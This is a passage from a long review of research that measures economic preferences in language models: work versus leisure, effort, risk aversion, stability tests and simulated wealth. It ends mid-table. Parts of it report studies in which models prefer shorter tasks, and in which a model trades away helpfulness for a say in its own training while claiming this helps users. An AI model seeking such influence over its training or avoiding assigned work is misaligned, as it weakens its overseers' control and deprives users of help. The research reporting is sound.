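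The decline since 1870 fits Hanson's theory, but it could also have happened without any change in values. Suppose the worker in the example has no other income, needs $80 a day to survive, and gets satisfaction from spending only above that amount. The best number of hours to work is then h = 8 + 40 / w, which is 12 hours at a wage of $10, 10 hours at $20 and 9 hours at $40.

Foragers don't fit this formula because they are poor but work few hours. One possible reason is that extra work brings them little, since meat spoils and a successful hunter has to share it. A prompt that only says a character is poor therefore leaves out important information about what another hour of work would earn.

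### Choosing as a worker

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is the most recent comparison of models and people. It repeats a 2017 field experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which applicants for call-centre work chose between two jobs with identical duties. One was a standard nine-to-five office job of 40 hours a week. The other had a different arrangement, such as a flexible schedule, a choice of hours up to 40 a week, work from home, or a timetable set by the employer a week ahead. The wages varied, so the choices showed how much pay applicants would give up for each arrangement.

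Saxena and colleagues gave these choices to eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 29 wage gaps and two overall pay levels, presented the jobs in both orders and repeated each question six times. As the wage gap grew, the share of human applicants who chose the better-paid job rose gradually. The language models instead switched abruptly at some wage gap, nearly always choosing one job below it and the other above it.

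The researchers measured, in dollars of hourly pay, the average distance between each model's choices and the applicants' choices. The closest language model was $1.55 away. They also tested "decision models", a new kind of AI model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. The best of these was $1.14 away and reproduced the gradual curve.

The abrupt switch may be reasonable, because the human curve combines many people with different tastes, whereas each language model answered repeatedly as the same unspecified applicant. One person who values working from home at exactly $2 an hour would also switch abruptly at $2. The result does show that a single model is a poor substitute for a population. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25 to 30% of applicants chose at random through inattention, compared with an estimate of zero for the language models. Saxena and colleagues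 removed the effect of this inattention before comparing the models with people.

The experiment measures the price of flexibility. Only the option to choose one's hours comes close to a choice between work and leisure, and no applicant had unearned income. The job search that Cook and colleagues used to measure patience is similarly limited, because the worker chooses which wage to accept but not how long to work.

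*Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) varied income in a study of how much a traveller would pay to shorten a journey. Richer people usually pay more to save an hour. The language model's valuation of time was less sensitive to income than people's, and it rose when the options offered put a higher price on time. Both problems could arise when a researcher asks a model to choose working hours. A weak response to wealth may only reflect the model's low sensitivity to income, and a menu of "4, 6 or 8 hours" may itself affect the answer.

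### Solving the worker's problem

Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) include labour supply in *STEER-ME*, a large multiple-choice test of economic reasoning in which each question has one correct answer. They tested 27 models, from Llama 2 7B to o1-preview, across many areas of economics. Only o1-preview was consistently among the best. The others sometimes answered a simpler question than the one asked, or worked backwards from the options without solving the problem.

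These models are now old, but their errors still matter when measuring preferences. If a model answers 8 hours regardless of the worker's other income, its answer may reflect an unusual preference about work, or it may have failed to take that income into account. To distinguish the two, a researcher can first give the model the utility formula and ask for the number of hours that maximizes utility. If the model answers correctly, the researcher can then remove the formula and describe only the worker's circumstances.

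A correct answer can also mislead. A capable model might recognise the textbook problem, assume logarithmic utility and reply that the worker with $160 a day should work 4 hours. Lottery winners reduce their work far less than the formula predicts, so an answer of exactly 4 suggests that the model calculated it rather than estimated what a person would do.

### Models choosing their own tasks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then do the ones they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke acronyms). The researchers compared how often models chose the shorter version of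 tedious and creative tasks that required about the same amount of text.

Models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. It was stronger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and tedium aversion was 0.83. Among the nine that did not reason, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

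A model that post-training had taught to avoid errors would make the same choices as one that disliked tedium. The tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, so a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake, while a crossword clue can't be wrong in the same way. Testing tedious tasks on which the models never make mistakes would help separate the two explanations. The prompt also gave the models no reason to prefer the longer version, since nobody needed the extra conversions.

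In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues define "leisure" as what models write when they can write anything. They collected 400 such essays, of which a model classified 84% as contemplative. Memory and attention were the most common subjects. The researchers then used a language model to write 20 questions that would draw out similar writing, and had the models choose between these and 180 questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the "leisure" questions, ahead of requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. But the same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so they may have chosen the leisure questions partly because these were better written than the public's questions on Quora.

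Even if the preference between work and leisure is real, it is a preference for one kind of work over another. When given free time and a set of tools, the more capable models did more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 also suggest that models do not simply avoid effort. Anthropic varied one feature of a task at a time and had the model choose between the altered task and a fixed set of other tasks. Mythos 5 liked difficult tasks more than any other model tested did, although its preference weakened for the hardest ones. It also favoured tasks that required invention. It most disliked harmful requests, such as those for help with sabotage or disinformation.

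These choices may be specific to the assistant character that developers train the model to play. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that tracks which tasks a model prefers, and the pattern's response reversed when the model played an evil character.

Other studies offer the model something for giving up a preferred task, or let it leave. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), an AI agent could read letters it liked or earn coins by reading others. A model that takes the coins may care little about the letters, or may assume that the aim of any game with coins is to collect them. The paper argues that if models assumed this, all of them would have maximised their coins in every condition. This argument is only partly convincing, because models could also differ in how well they understood the game.

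*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) tested whether models want to end conversations. One method pauses the conversation, asks the model whether it would like to stop, and tells it that the answer will not affect what happens next. This measures a stated wish, since the model gives up nothing by leaving. The order of the two options could affect the answer considerably, so the paper also tested the reverse order.

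Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to choose between improvements to its own situation, such as a say in its training, and improvements to its helpfulness. It chose the improvement to its situation over the largest gains in helpfulness in 9% of cases when only the current conversation's copy of the model would benefit, and in 24% when all copies would. In 73% of the answers that favoured its own situation, it argued that the change would also be good for users. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to give up helpfulness for improvements to its own situation. The trades were hypothetical, and the benefits offered were not equivalent to time off.

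### Pay and effort

People usually give up leisure for pay. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio et al., 2026) tested whether promised pay affects models' performance on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. The 23 models answered 68.1% of questions correctly when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6% when it promised 50 cents for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

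Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model cannot adjust its effort because every prompt triggers the same fixed computation. This is too strong for models that reason before answering, which can reason for longer or shorter. The experiment limited this variation by setting adjustable models to high effort and capping every answer at 2,048 tokens. It also could not detect fatigue, because each question started a new conversation with no memory of earlier questions.

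*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) showed, using seven models and four writing tasks, that models can adjust their effort to some extent. Adding a plea to do well improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, according to judges who did not know which version was which. Zhou and Ackerman also promised the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for one it had ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

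In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o, choices between two tasks, with a promised $1,000 reward for one of them. The reward made the models much more likely to choose that task, but this kind of encouragement did not reliably improve their work. Describing a task as futile made models avoid it and also lowered the quality of their answers. A model that chooses extra paid hours in a prompt might therefore put in no more effort if it had to work them.

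Persistence may be a better measure than quality, because it is closer to time spent. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to send cryptocurrency to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models tried more times for recipients they had said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

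The number of tokens a model uses for reasoning is a less reliable measure of effort. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), models decided how to divide tasks between a person and an AI. All ten models whose reasoning tokens could be counted used more of them when the person's enjoyment conflicted with accuracy, and nine of the ten used fewer when the stakes were high. A model can therefore reason at length because a decision is difficult rather than because it is willing to work.

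### Repetitive work and political attitudes

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) examined how unpleasant work affects a model's stated views. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers varied four conditions independently.

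| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of unexplained rejection |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip, or favouring a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Threat | None, or a warning that weak workers might be shut down and replaced |

Afterwards, the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those that had gone through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, by about 2 to 5% of the scale. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Neither pay nor how the manager treated the models had a large effect.

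Imas, Hall and Nguyen consider the effect meaningful because it was as large as 0.6 standard deviations for Sonnet. But repeated answers from one model tend to vary little, so even a small shift can look large when measured in standard deviations.

The harder condition combined extra work with unfairness, since the manager kept rejecting adequate summaries without saying what was wrong. The study's title attributes the effect to overwork, but the unfairness could also have contributed. Adding a condition with six rounds of useful feedback would test whether repetition alone has the same effect.

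In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. They rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New copies then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Copies that read notes from the harder condition still expressed less faith in the system, on average.

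The researchers accept that the models were role-playing in a sense, and may have adopted the views of people who do such work. In some of their writing, the models also recognized that they were in a study. The results look more like the complaints of industrial workers, a subject well covered in the models' training data. They do not fit Hanson's picture of farmers, who do long, dull work and accept authority.

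The study measured the models' attitudes but not how much they chose to work, because none of them could stop early, refuse another revision or give up credits for less work. To measure labour supply, a researcher could end each session by offering another document for extra credits and count how many models decline. Giving some models a large balance of credits beforehand would test for an income effect.

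## Testing whether a measured preference is stable

A model that picks a sure $50 over a coin flip for $120 looks risk-averse. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check that the choice stays the same after changes that make no economic difference, such as listing the coin flip first. If such a change reverses the model's ranking, so that it now prefers the flip, the researcher can't say which option the model prefers. If it alters only the strength of the preference, so that the model picks the $50 in 60% of its answers instead of 95%, the problem is less serious, but it still distorts any estimate based on how often the model picks each option.

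### Logits as utilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the strength of an open model's preferences directly from its logits, whereas economists have to infer the strength of a person's preferences from many choices. Their method builds on the economist Daniel McFadden's model of human choice, in which a person assigns each option a utility, adds a random shock to each, and picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance of each choice is given by the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. The logits take the place of the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks.

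This match holds for any language model, including one that always picks the first letter, so it does not prove that the model has preferences. The logits also have to behave as utilities should. Buchanan and Foster checked this with six tests on seven open and five closed models, estimating the closed models' preferences mostly from repeated answers. Each question described investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

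| Test | What the model has to do | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for every model |
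| Independence | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models always ranked a clearly better portfolio first, and their preferences were rarely circular. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest transitivity score, and the other eleven models scored at least 0.95.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

value = return − β × (variance + return²),

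where the variance is the square of the standard deviation and a higher β (beta) means more risk aversion. Every model was risk-averse, with estimates from 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. A is worth 5 − β(100 + 25), or 5 − 125β. B is worth 12 − β(1,225 + 144), or 12 − 1,369β. The two are equal when 1,244β = 7, so a chooser switches from B to A when β rises above about 0.0056. At GPT-4o's β of 0.007, A is worth 4.1 and B is worth 2.4, so it chooses A. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's β of 0.005, A is worth 4.4 and B is worth 5.2, so it chooses B.

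Neither preference is strong. Buchanan and Foster convert a difference in value into a difference in logits by multiplying it by a second estimate, κ (kappa), which measures how decisively a model responds to value. κ is 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6. Without position bias, GPT-4o would therefore choose A about 66% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 would choose B about 56% of the time.

### Repeating the question and swapping the options

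The first test is to ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation and at a temperature well above zero. If the answers vary, the preference is weak, but the ranking is in doubt only when the split is close to even. A model that picks A in 60% of answers, for example, still ranks A first.

Next, the researcher swaps the order of the options. A model fails if it keeps choosing the same position, such as whichever portfolio comes first. Suppose the first option's logit is 3 higher than the second's when portfolio X comes first, and 1 higher when portfolio Y comes first. The bias toward the first position is the average of these gaps, 2, and the preference for X is half their difference, 1. The model will usually choose Y when Y comes first, even though it prefers X.

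Nine of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models had reflexivity scores below 0.1, so on average they gave one of two identical portfolios more than 95% of the probability. Buchanan and Foster's further tests of the seven open models show that position also affects choices between different portfolios, although they consider the preference between identical ones harmless because it makes no difference which one a model picks. Position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was clearly better, 14% when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal estimated value.

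Position therefore changes the ranking mainly when the options are close. This is a problem for most methods in this field, because they estimate certainty equivalents and discount factors from the point where a model switches from one option to the other, and its preference is weakest there.

Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide position bias, as it did for two Claude models' choices about patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B that it needed its money by a deadline, then offered it a choice between a payment before the deadline and a larger one after it. The model chose the late payment 47 to 53% of the time, which looks like indifference but mostly reflects the positions of the options.

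In choices between gambles, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly responded to order, unlike the conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a model that calculates expected payoffs can easily ignore the order.

The order of options can affect the choices of reasoning models too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), models chose among three products. Listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by about 31 percentage points for GPT-5, 32 for o3 and 37 for DeepSeek-R1, although customer ratings mattered much more. The experiment covered only 20 sets of products.

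Prompting an ordinary model to reason does not replace reasoning training. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models reason before choosing, position bias grew in all four. The models' preferences also became stronger, but the bias grew proportionally more.

### Rewording the question and changing its surroundings

In the third test, the researcher changes the wording but keeps the numbers. Buchanan and Foster tried two alternatives to their main prompt. One was compact, with almost no sentences, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" instead of "choose". The table shows the estimates of β for the seven open models.

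| Model | Main wording | Compact wording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the seven models in the main wording, the least in the compact wording and the most in the version with synonyms. Its logits barely respond to the portfolios, so small changes can easily shift its estimate. In the choice between 5% and 12% returns, the first three models in the table would each switch portfolios in at least one wording, while the other four would choose the riskier one in every wording. Rewording can change which of two portfolios a model prefers and how the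 models rank by risk aversion. The published standard errors do not include this variation. Ministral's standard error is 0.0003, but a change of wording lowers its estimate by 0.007.

A harder version of the test describes the same outcomes as gains or losses. In one version of a question from Kahneman and Tversky, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip that loses $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the person ends up with $1,500 by choosing the certain option and with $1,000 or $2,000 by choosing the coin flip. Most people choose the certain option in the first version and the coin flip in the second.

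In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put this and similar questions to models released in 2023 and 2024. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more of the irrational answers typical of people. Claude 2 gave one such answer, Claude 3 Haiku three and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

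Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback during post-training made the larger models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their answers to questions with a correct solution. Larger models may also have memorized typical human answers, since many of the questions come from well-known papers. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only slightly more rational. The trend toward human-like preferences does not seem to extend to models trained to reason, which Ge and colleagues found were largely unaffected by whether a choice was framed as a gain or a loss.

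Ge and colleagues also replaced stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This changed the leading reasoning models' choices moderately and the conversational models' choices a lot. Some change is reasonable, because a gamble with a 70% chance of winning might win 15 times out of 20, which suggests better odds than it has. But the difference between the two groups of models can't be due to the samples alone.

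Material unrelated to the question can also affect a model's answer. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed eight GPT models pictures of happy or unhappy scenes, such as a successful marriage proposal or a sports team losing, and asked what memories each brought to mind. The models then chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. They had to judge from earlier results whether the stock was good, with a 75% chance of paying, or bad, with a 25% chance. A risk-neutral investor should buy the stock only if the chance that it is good exceeds 80%.

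Although the prompt stated that the pictures were unrelated to the investment, models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. Zheng concludes that the pictures affected how the models acted on their beliefs but not the beliefs themselves. However, when the models had to estimate the chance immediately after seeing the pictures, they affected the estimates too.

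The effect was weaker in GPT-5 models. It also largely disappeared once Zheng accounted for how positive the models' written memories were, so the text a model had just written probably mattered more than the picture. In a related experiment, Zheng fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative reviews.

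These results matter for experiments on poverty because a description of hunger and unpaid rent is also gloomy, and gloom alone may make a model avoid a risky investment. Researchers can check this by adding a condition that is equally gloomy but does not involve money, such as the end of a friendship.

### Adding an irrelevant option

The fourth test adds an option that nobody should want. A model that prefers A to B should still do so when C, which is worse than both, joins the list. For this test, Buchanan and Foster's score is

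2 / (1 + F),

where F is the factor by which the odds between A and B change. The highest score, 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a change of about 17%, and the lowest, 0.12 for Gemma 4, to a change of about fifteenfold. If the odds in favour of A fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, A still wins almost every time. If they start at 3 to 1, the same change makes B the favourite by 5 to 1. Failure therefore always affects the strength of preference, but it reverses the ranking only when the options were fairly close.

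The score partly measures how decisive a model is. Gemma 4's logits respond to value almost 40 times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B's do, so the same proportional disturbance changes its odds far more. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of one model to have the same attitude to risk but different levels of decisiveness, the most decisive copy scored 0.50 and the least decisive scored 0.95. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its rankings are less stable than other models'.

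Counting reversals is therefore also useful. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) counted them for a decision model called Jev as it sorted text, such as bank customers' questions, into categories. Every kind of added option changed the odds, but the model's first choice changed in only 5 to 6% of cases, or 15% when the new option was nearly a copy of an existing one. For cases that were already close, the rates were 14 to 16% and 31%. These tasks have correct answers, so the rates may differ for economic choices.

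A near-copy is also a less fair test than a clearly worse option. Suppose someone takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. They will probably still take the train half the time and split their other trips between the two buses. The odds between the train and the red bus change from even to 2 to 1, although the person's tastes have not changed.

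### Changing the answer format

In the fifth test, the researcher measures the same preference by asking for a different kind of answer, such as a price instead of a choice. An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the likelier win in pairs like this but demand a higher price to sell the bet with the larger prize. Choosing and pricing then rank the two bets in opposite orders, which is the most serious kind of failure.

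A preregistered experiment found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, it obtained the choice and the two prices in separate conversations. The choices and prices disagreed 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% of the time at the highest.

Random answers would disagree about half the time, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than the first figure alone. At the lowest settings, models chose the likelier win but put a higher price on the larger prize in 39% of comparisons, and did the opposite in only 10%. Some disagreement would remain even if the separate answers were matched as favourably as possible. This minimum fell only from 34% to 27%, while the rest, which could be due to random variation, fell from 14% to 4%. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come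 from answers becoming less random, and most of the systematic reversal remained.

Randomness complicates such comparisons in people too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that researchers must make assumptions about random errors and about how much people differ to judge whether choices and valuations reflect the same preferences. Under the same assumptions, one human dataset looked largely consistent with stable preferences in a simple analysis but inconsistent with them in a more detailed one.

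Forcing a model to pick a letter can also make it appear to have a preference when it is indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models facing moral dilemmas also answer "equal" or "depends", left these answers out of the rankings, and reported their frequency separately. Adding these options to questions about money would show how many apparent preferences are really indifference.

Asking a model to explain its choice can also change the choice. Ge and colleagues found that one-sentence explanations brought most models closer to maximising expected payoffs, but longer mathematical explanations often moved them away again. A researcher who asks for explanations in only one condition may mistake this effect for a change in preferences.

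### Changing the task

The last test is whether a preference measured in one task predicts behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares 15 preference tests, ten established and five designed for the study, with three games in three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). In one game, each token a player contributes to a common fund returns less than a token to that player but raises the two players' total earnings. In another, players contribute to prevent a shared loss, and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

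In the preference tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's money. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's money and usually also cared less about the environment. The analysis allowed for short-sighted planning and random mistakes, so these are less likely to explain the difference. In every game, predictions based on the preference tests underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves.

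But the games also changed the social situation. The prompt disclosed the partner's fixed rule, so a model could treat the game as a puzzle rather than a chance to be generous. Offers also collapsed when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. The models were more consistent across the three games, since estimates from one game helped predict choices in another.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found more stability across tasks. Six models steered a drone, assigned priorities to hospital patients and invested money. In each task, they rated the danger and then chose one of five levels of caution. This let the researchers separate how dangerous a model rated a situation from how much risk it accepted.

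Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4, the sixth, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main test of agreement, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the other models' consistency. If rankings were random, five models would rank identically in all three tasks only once in 14,400 trials, or at most about once in 2,400 if the researchers could drop any one of six. A more plausible objection is that all three tasks used five levels of response, so a model's habits in using such scales could carry over between tasks. The models' sensitivity to growing danger also varied between tasks.

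*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used poker, a less familiar way to measure preferences. Six models played thirty sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of its hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4-Pro played about 18 to 23%. The differences between models were larger than the variation between sessions.

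The models then played against one another. Four did not significantly change how many hands they played, but GPT-5.4, the boldest, played even more and Gemini, the most cautious, played even fewer. In a separate experiment, Rong and colleagues raised the larger compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200, with a starting stack of 1,000. Most models then played fewer hands, but Gemini hardly changed.

A stable playing style may reflect how a model judges the game as well as its attitude to risk. How often a player should enter a hand depends on the cards, the opponents and the size of the compulsory bets, and models may judge these differently. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%, so some of Gemini's apparent caution may have been poor play.

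### Training a model to have a chosen preference

If a preference can be a property of a model, training should be able to create one. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral (β = 0.0001) and one more cautious (β = 0.0045). They calculated the logit gap each attitude implied for many pairs of portfolios and trained the model to match it. On new pairs, they estimated β at 0.000087 for the nearly neutral attitude and 0.00456 for the more cautious one.

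Each estimate is close to its target but more than three of its reported standard errors away, which contradicts Buchanan and Foster's statement that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The practical difference is small. The cautious model would still choose the riskier portfolio in the example above, and the nearly neutral one would do so more decisively.

The effect on stability was mixed. Both trained copies scored 0.99 for treating identical portfolios alike, up from 0.84 before training. On independence, the nearly neutral copy improved from the original model's 0.92 to 0.95, but the cautious copy fell to 0.80, even though the training penalised both for letting a worse third option change the odds. An earlier version of the training, focused on matching the logit gaps, also reached the right β, but its copies scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on independence. A model can therefore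 closely match a chosen attitude to risk and still fail a stability test. The experiment did not test whether the new attitude carries over to other tasks, such as choosing insurance or job offers.

### Traits or artifacts

The first evidence for stable traits is that models choose consistently between very different options. Rewording and reordering change many answers, but they almost never make a model prefer a portfolio that is worse in every respect. Most failures occur where a person would also hesitate. People also reverse their choices between gains and losses, or between choosing and pricing, and economists still find it useful to describe some people as more cautious than others. The evidence from poker and from Sun and colleagues' tasks suggests that differences between models can persist across sessions, opponents and subjects. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of models by caution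 also stayed moderately to highly consistent when the stakes rose a hundredfold.

Measured preferences may be artifacts, because models do best on the tests that least require a preference. A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the correct answer for anyone who likes money and dislikes risk, so choosing it mainly shows that the model can compare numbers. Transitivity is almost as easy, because any fixed rule that scores each portfolio separately will pass, including one copied from a finance textbook. Only choices that trade risk against return reveal a taste, and position and wording affect these choices most. The stability of reasoning models may not reflect a taste either, since calculating expected payoffs would also produce stable answers. And if a model is generous in one game but selfish in the next, its generosity was a response to the first game rather than a general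 preference.

Sun and colleagues' results support the claim that some models are consistently more cautious than others, and the poker results support a narrower claim about consistent styles of play. Neither shows how risk-averse a model is in absolute terms. Buchanan and Foster's main results show that a simple formula describes a model's choices well within one task and wording, but their rewording test shows that the estimate of β may not apply to another prompt. The comparison of preference tests with games is evidence against calling a model generous in general, but the model may still share consistently across similar situations. The experiments with pictures and prices show that even recent models' answers can depend on mood or format, so a preference measured in only one way remains uncertain.

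For an experiment on wealth, these tests are most useful as a baseline for how much a measured preference changes when the prompt changes but the model's wealth does not. Ministral's estimated risk aversion fell by more than half when the prompt was shortened, although the new prompt did not make the model richer. If it fell by the same amount after a prompt described the model as a millionaire, the researcher would have no reason to attribute the drop to wealth. To detect an effect of wealth, the researcher needs several rewordings of both the rich and the poor prompt that keep the same meaning, and a difference between rich and poor that is clearly larger than the differences among the rewordings.

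## Varying a model's wealth in a prompt

A researcher can vary a model's simulated wealth by stating a balance ("you have $40 in savings"), by assigning a persona such as a struggling worker or an heir, or by describing a world where resources are abundant or scarce. The idea dates from the early economic experiments on language models. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposed giving models endowments, information and preferences and observing what they choose, much as economists do with the rational agents in their theories.

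Stating a balance in the prompt suits tests of standard economics, but testing Morris's theory requires describing a world. Giving the model a persona also implies an upbringing, an education and a set of habits. That helps when testing Inglehart's theory, but it makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the model's preferences.

### What extra money should do to a bet

In Gneezy and Potters's betting task, where the chooser has $10 and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet, wealth can have a large effect without any change in preferences. Someone with logarithmic utility and total wealth W, including the $10, picks the bet b that maximises

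0.33 × ln(W + 2.5b) + 0.67 × ln(W − b).

The best bet is 6.2% of W, up to the limit of $10.

| Savings besides the $10 | Best bet |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0.62 |
| $40 | $3.10 |
| $90 | $6.20 |
| $151 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $10 |

A model that bets 62 cents with no savings and $10 with $1,000 in savings therefore has an r of 1 in both cases. A researcher who left the savings out of the second calculation would conclude that the model had become risk-neutral or even risk-loving. With an r of 1, the model bets the $10 limit at every balance above $151, so comparing $10,000 with $1 million would show no difference. A more cautious model, with an r of 3, bets 20 cents without savings and reaches the $10 limit at about $490 in savings.

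People do not follow this formula closely. Most adults in rich countries own more than $151, yet people in these experiments usually bet only part of the money, apparently because they consider a small bet separately from the rest of their finances. A model that imitates people might therefore ignore its stated balance, while one that solves the textbook problem would bet all the money. Hanson's theory and the textbook theory both predict bolder bets, so observing them would not favour Hanson's.

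A model may also ignore its balance because it skips the story and goes straight to the numbers. Among answers that followed expected value, Mikaelson and colleagues found that the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. They also tried adding 31 sentences to a gamble, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. With the most extreme fifth of the versions excluded, these sentences had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, but they moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by as much as 0.9 tokens on a gamble worth 10 on average. If a sentence about savings has no effect on a model like GPT-5.6, the result may reflect how the model answers rather than its attitude to wealth.

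In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. If a study discards refusals, the rich prompts left in its data could differ from the poor ones in more than wealth.

### A slot machine and three characters

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor character. In each round the model either placed a bet, which a win would double, or stopped for good. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. The third started at 40%, and its chance of paying out rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. Dubedy did not give the model the odds. Each character played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine.

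| Character | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average risk rating by the model (0 to 100) |
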